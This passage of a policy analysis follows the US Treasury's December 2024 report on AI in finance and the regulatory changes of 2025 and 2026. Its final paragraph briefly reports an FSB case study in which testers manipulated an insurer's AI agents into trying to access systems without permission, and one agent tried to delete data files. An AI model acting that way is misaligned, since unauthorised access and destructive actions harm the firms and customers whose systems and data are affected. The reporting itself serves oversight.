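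Treasury's wording for regulators is much softer. They should "continue coordinating" and "consider clarifying or supplementing" data standards. Several of them are independent of Treasury, which explains some of this caution, but Treasury did not ask much of itself either. A 2020 law requires Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network to write rules on how firms should test new technology for complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, with particular attention to approaches such as machine learning. The report describes this duty but leaves it out of the recommendations. Some respondents had wanted Treasury to lead an interagency group on AI, but the recommendations do not propose one or set any deadlines.

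### The request to Congress

Treasury's only request to Congress was to ensure that the relevant agencies have adequate power to examine the outside suppliers of the firms they regulate and to take enforcement action against those suppliers. FSOC had made the same recommendation in its 2024 annual report.

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency already had such a power under the Bank Service Company Act. When a bank hires another company for work such as bookkeeping or data processing, the bank's regulator can examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. Some respondents urged the government to explore using this power for AI suppliers. A federal examiner has far more leverage over a large technology company than a community bank does.

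The main two agencies that lacked the power to examine suppliers were the National Credit Union Administration and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Jensen and Laxton did not name them. Congress had given the credit union regulator a temporary version of this power before 2000, when officials feared widespread computer failures, and let it expire at the end of 2001. So if a bank and a credit union bought the same AI model from the same company, only the bank's regulator could examine that company.

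Closing that gap would not settle how far the Bank Service Company Act reaches when a bank's supplier has built its product on another developer's general-purpose model and the bank has no contract with that developer. Congress passed the Act in 1962 with tasks such as sorting cheques in mind.

### A quiet reception

The report drew little public response, and most of it was summary. FedScoop's *Treasury AI report seeks to mitigate risks in financial services sector* described an industry "fed up with patchwork regulations". The recommendations omitted the override of state law that the ABA had asked for, but ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department releases recommendations for financial sector AI strategy* (2024) neither praised nor criticised them. National Law Review's *Treasury Highlights AI's Potential and Risks in Financial Services* (2025), a legal alert, noted Treasury's "dual focus"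 on innovation and risk and advised firms to review their compliance. Consumer groups and members of Congress seem to have said little about the report in public.

Mondaq's *The Treasury's AI Report* (2025), another legal commentary, highlighted that many respondents favoured more oversight, contrary to the popular idea that AI needs less. This is true, but the respondents included consumer groups and a regulator, and much of the extra oversight the bankers wanted was for nonbanks and technology companies.

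The timing probably accounts for some of the silence. Treasury published the report six weeks after a presidential election and 32 days before the new administration took office. In the Treasury's *Treasury Releases Report on the Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Under Secretary Nellie Liang said the Biden administration believed continued engagement of this kind was important, but the next administration would decide whether to continue it. The report's content may have mattered as much as its timing, since it set no new rules or deadlines and so gave lobbyists little to fight over.

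Another report on AI came out the same week and attracted more comment. On 17 December a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives published 253 pages with 89 recommendations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce published *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024) the same day. A day later the American Fintech Council (2024), a trade body, said it "wholeheartedly agrees" with the recommendations. By 20 December, Iyer and Hendrix (2024) had collected fifteen responses in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*. The House report was likely to get more attention because it covered many parts of the economy and came from people who could introduce bills.

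Its finance chapter overlapped with Treasury's report. ABA Banking Journal's *Congressional task force recommends favorable regulatory environment for AI adoption* (2024) reports that the task force, like Treasury, wanted to maintain consumer protections and make sure small firms could adopt AI. The task force went further in asking regulators to build their own expertise. It also wanted policymakers to weigh the merits of sandboxes, which the CFPB had argued against and Treasury's recommendations did not mention. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* reported that the task force thought it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to pass its final legislation on AI that year, and the task force encouraged regulators to use their existing authority. This did not rule out a narrow law on supplier examinations of the kind Treasury wanted.

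The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton published one of the more detailed commentaries, *Treasury’s Post-2024 RFI Report on AI in Financial Services* (2025), on 24 January 2025, four days after the inauguration. The firm judged that the report "largely reinforces existing discussions" while offering useful practical recommendations. That seems fair, since most of the ideas had already appeared in respondents' letters, FSOC's reports or Treasury's March 2024 study of cybersecurity.

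Debevoise also expected new guidance, standards and laws within 12 months that would significantly affect which uses of generative AI financial firms could adopt, which would need heavy compliance work, and which the law would prohibit. It based this forecast on Treasury's March and December reports, but the December recommendations offer little support for it because they propose no prohibitions and set no timetable.

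The firm was unsure which issues would remain a priority under President Trump, but it expected four to do so: avoiding a patchwork of inconsistent rules, agreeing on definitions, strengthening consumer protection and sharing information.

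## What happened to the recommendations in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and in July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, a set of policies to speed up American AI. The revocation had little direct effect on the December report, because the old order had required Treasury's March 2024 cybersecurity study but not the December report, and the December report had created no rules to repeal.

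Treasury kept working on several of the report's subjects, but its officials credited that work to the new order and the AI Action Plan. Their main announcements do not mention the December report. Some later steps resemble its recommendations, but nothing shows that the recommendations led to those steps.

### A shared vocabulary and a framework for finance

The closest matches to the report's recommendations came in February 2026, when Treasury announced six resources on AI for financial firms. The resources came from a group of executives and officials that brought together two standing bodies, a committee of federal and state financial regulators and an industry council. Treasury officials said in *Treasury Announces Public-Private Initiative to Strengthen Cybersecurity and Risk Management for AI* that the work covered governance, data practices, transparency, fraud and digital identity,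 and would particularly help small and mid-sized firms.

Treasury published the first two resources on 19 February, including a lexicon of AI terms. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury releases first of AI resources* (2026), the lexicon draws on industry standards and government sources, and Treasury hopes it will improve communication in areas from risk management to contract negotiation. For instance, if a supplier promises to tell a bank before adding AI to a product, both need to mean the same thing by "AI". Respondents asked for common definitions in 2024, but Treasury's five recommendations left them out. The lexicon has no legal force, so it does not settle Miller's question of how a law should define AI.

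The other resource, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, adapts NIST's voluntary framework to finance. *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Cooley, describes its two parts. A financial institution first answers a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. It then uses a table of 230 control objectives, or results its safeguards should achieve, sorted by stage of adoption. A credit union whose only AI is a purchased fraud filter should therefore have less to do than a bank that uses models throughout its business.

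Cooley thought the framework significant because it gives firms concrete steps as well as principles. It is also the finance version of NIST's framework that respondents had asked for in 2024. But a bank still cannot be sure that following the new framework will satisfy its examiner. Another law firm, ZwillGen, predicted in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) that examiners, auditors and contract negotiators would refer to both resources even where no regulator had adopted them. Firms could then treat these voluntary resources as compulsory.

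American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* names the Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, as a co-author of that list. Its involvement probably makes the controls more practical, though firms also have an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

Derek Theurer, who was performing the duties of Deputy Treasury Secretary, tied both resources to the AI Action Plan, saying that carrying out the plan "requires practical resources that institutions can use" (Cyber Daily, *US Treasury releases resources to guide financial sector AI use*, 2026). Treasury's March 2024 cybersecurity study is a closer forerunner of these resources than the December report. It called for a common AI lexicon, an expansion of NIST's framework for finance, and work on fraud data and digital identity.

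From March to May 2026, Treasury held four roundtables called the AI Innovation Series, run by FSOC's office and Treasury's AI Transformation Office. The four themes were strategy and governance, efficiency, cybersecurity and risk management, and financial stability and economic security. According to Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, participants wanted clearer and more consistent regulation and further contact with government, as had many respondents to its 2024 request. Treasury listed the participants as financial institutions, technology firms and regulators, and did not mention the consumer groups that had answered that request.

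Treasury's emphasis had also changed. Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for FSOC, argued that outdated regulation can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance can become "a source of financial stability risk". The argument is strongest for defensive tools, since a bank that cannot use AI to detect AI-assisted fraud is more exposed to it. A delay in approving a new credit model would less obviously threaten the financial system.

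Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, reported that in April NIST began developing a version of its framework for critical infrastructure. NIST later asked for comments, due by 6 October, on a draft framework for testing and evaluating AI systems. That draft may be relevant to the question Miller raised in 2024 of how a bank should test a language model.

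### Model guidance that leaves out generative AI

Banks kept asking for clearer supervisory guidance after the change of administration. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a trade group, asked the federal government to clarify how guidance on model risk and third-party risk applied to banks, nonbanks and their suppliers. It also wanted agencies to improve their staff's knowledge of AI, and to let banks share supervisory information with suppliers when the banks needed their help to answer an examiner.

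On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced the 2011 model risk management guidance. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets out a narrower and more lenient approach.

| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative models, such as credit scores | Covered | Covered, except simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules |
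| Generative AI and AI agents | Not addressed specifically; methods outside the definition of a model still needed a "rigorous control process" | Excluded |
| Size of bank | No threshold at the Federal Reserve or OCC; $1 billion in assets at the FDIC, with exceptions | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Role in examinations | Examiners checked banks' models against it | Failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" |

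A machine-learning model that predicts defaults still falls under the guidance, but a chatbot built on an LLM does not. The agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and said they would soon ask for public comments on banks' use of both. The consulting firm CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (9 July 2026) still described that request as planned. Miller had asked the agencies to publish a draft and take comments before updating the guidance.

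The OCC attributed the revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. Its bulletin does not cite the December report. It also does not explain how NIST's framework fits with examiners' expectations, which was Jensen and Laxton's clearest request to regulators. Debevoise had expected that new rules would show within a year which uses of generative AI were acceptable. Fifteen months after that forecast, the banking agencies had left generative AI out of their main guidance on models.

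Generative AI is still subject to supervision despite the exclusion. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to it. But those duties do not specify how much testing is enough, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to work out many of the problems themselves, especially with AI agents.

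American Banker's commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defended the agencies, arguing that the technology was changing too fast for any fixed framework. It also praised them for recognising that a bank can take a risk by failing to use models. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to omit basic expectations, such as keeping a list of the systems in use and naming someone responsible for each. Those expectations would still apply when the models changed.

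By June 2026, banking regulators had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of U.S. banks, published a guide for examiners. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the guide contains questions examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for sorting AI uses by risk. The guide could matter most to community banks, which the April guidance largely does not cover.

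The OCC (2026) also gave its examiners a framework for evaluating what it calls "Super Intelligence". The term usually means a machine far more capable than people, but the OCC applies it to systems that banks use for ordinary business, including credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The framework covers AI agents and has 16 components, among them human control, testing, suppliers and "model risk management extensions". National banks therefore know more than they did in April about what an examiner may look for.

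In October 2026, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked federal regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. The senator warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. That month, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain those risks.

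### Consumer protection

In June 2025 the SEC withdrew its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, along with other unfinished proposals from the Biden years. The rule would have made brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in their technology, such as a trading app steering customers towards frequent trades because the broker earned more from them. Supporters thought disclosure was too weak a remedy for steering built into an app. Trade groups objected that the SEC's definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover ordinary spreadsheets. Brokers and advisers still have their older duties to act in customers' interests.

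The CFPB made a larger change in April 2026, when it adopted a rule ending the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule was largely unchanged from the November 2025 proposal. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, all effective from 21 July 2026. None of these changes removes lenders' duty to give rejected applicants specific reasons, which the CFPB had applied to AI in its 2022 and 2023 circulars.

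The CFPB based the first change on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics. According to KPMG's (2026) summary, the CFPB argued that those words do not refer to the effects of an action, so the Act does not cover unintentional disparities. KPMG also noted that the rule carries out executive orders on fair lending. The rule is not based on Jensen and Laxton's suggestion of clearer guidance on testing for discrimination.

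Under the old interpretation, a lender that kept model A in the invented example above might have had to explain why model B, with its smaller disparity and slightly lower accuracy, did not meet its business need. Under the new interpretation, the CFPB will not challenge that choice unless it suspects that the lender meant to discriminate, and intent is hard to find in a model trained only to predict defaults.

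Supporters expect the rule to lower costs. Winthrop's *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, said the rule could reduce banks' compliance and litigation risk. The rule could also spare lenders disagreements over which fairness metric an examiner would use. The National Consumer Law Center, Williamson's organisation, opposed the rule. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argued that the rule destroys the CFPB's fair lending enforcement and practically ends for-profit programmes for historically underserved borrowers. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) described the effects test as a tool for finding unintended bias.

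Lenders may not want to stop testing their models for disparate impact yet. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautioned that courts might not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA, and that a later administration could reverse it. The rule also does not change the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this Act allows disparate-impact claims, so a mortgage lender can still face one over its model.

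### Suppliers and state laws

Treasury's one request to Congress, for wider powers to examine suppliers, gained support in May 2025 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In a report on AI in finance, the GAO again urged Congress to consider restoring the National Credit Union Administration's power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers, which only Congress can do. The GAO had first suggested this in 2015, long before Treasury's report. It also found the regulator's guidance on model risk too limited and recommended an update, which the regulator could make without Congress.

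Overriding state AI laws, which Treasury had not recommended, became a higher political priority in 2025. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft legislation for a single national policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

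Supporters of an override argued, as Miller and SIFMA had to Treasury, that firms should not have to follow dozens of different rules. Opponents did not want to give up state protections before Congress had passed any of its own. In September 2026 state attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasted their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. The fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to Treasury in 2024 had been more worried about too much regulation.

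### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft expectations for generative AI and agents for consultation on 10 June 2026. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), contains 12 practices. The first four concern the whole organisation, such as what the board of directors should oversee. The next six cover an AI system's initial risk assessment, model selection, data, explainability, performance and human oversight. The last two cover cybersecurity and suppliers.

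The practices leave firms much discretion. For example, the FSB suggested that firms use a more explainable model where appropriate and feasible, or add other controls to compensate. Consumer Reports had proposed a stricter approach in 2024, with directly interpretable models for credit decisions. The FSB described its practices as a "menu", told small firms that they could use only the relevant ones, and did not present them as an international standard. It did not write them in response to the newest risks from the most advanced models, though the FSB (2026) thought some of them would help.

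This matches Treasury's first recommendation, which called for international work on consistent standards. The FSB's references include NIST's 2023 framework and the 2011 U.S. guidance on models, which U.S. regulators had replaced two months earlier. They do not include Treasury's December 2024 report. The FSB presented the work as building on its own studies and those of other international bodies.

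Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, nevertheless chaired the FSB committee responsible for the draft and described the planned final version as a U.S. contribution to the G20, the group of large economies. The Federal Reserve had left generative AI out of its model guidance in April, yet in June one of its leaders was promoting international practices that covered it. The two positions are compatible, since the FSB's practices are voluntary and cover much more than models. But the practices weaken the argument that the technology was moving too fast for regulators to write anything useful about it.

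The FSB published the final version on 15 October with stronger advice on agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In one of its case studies, described in DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.
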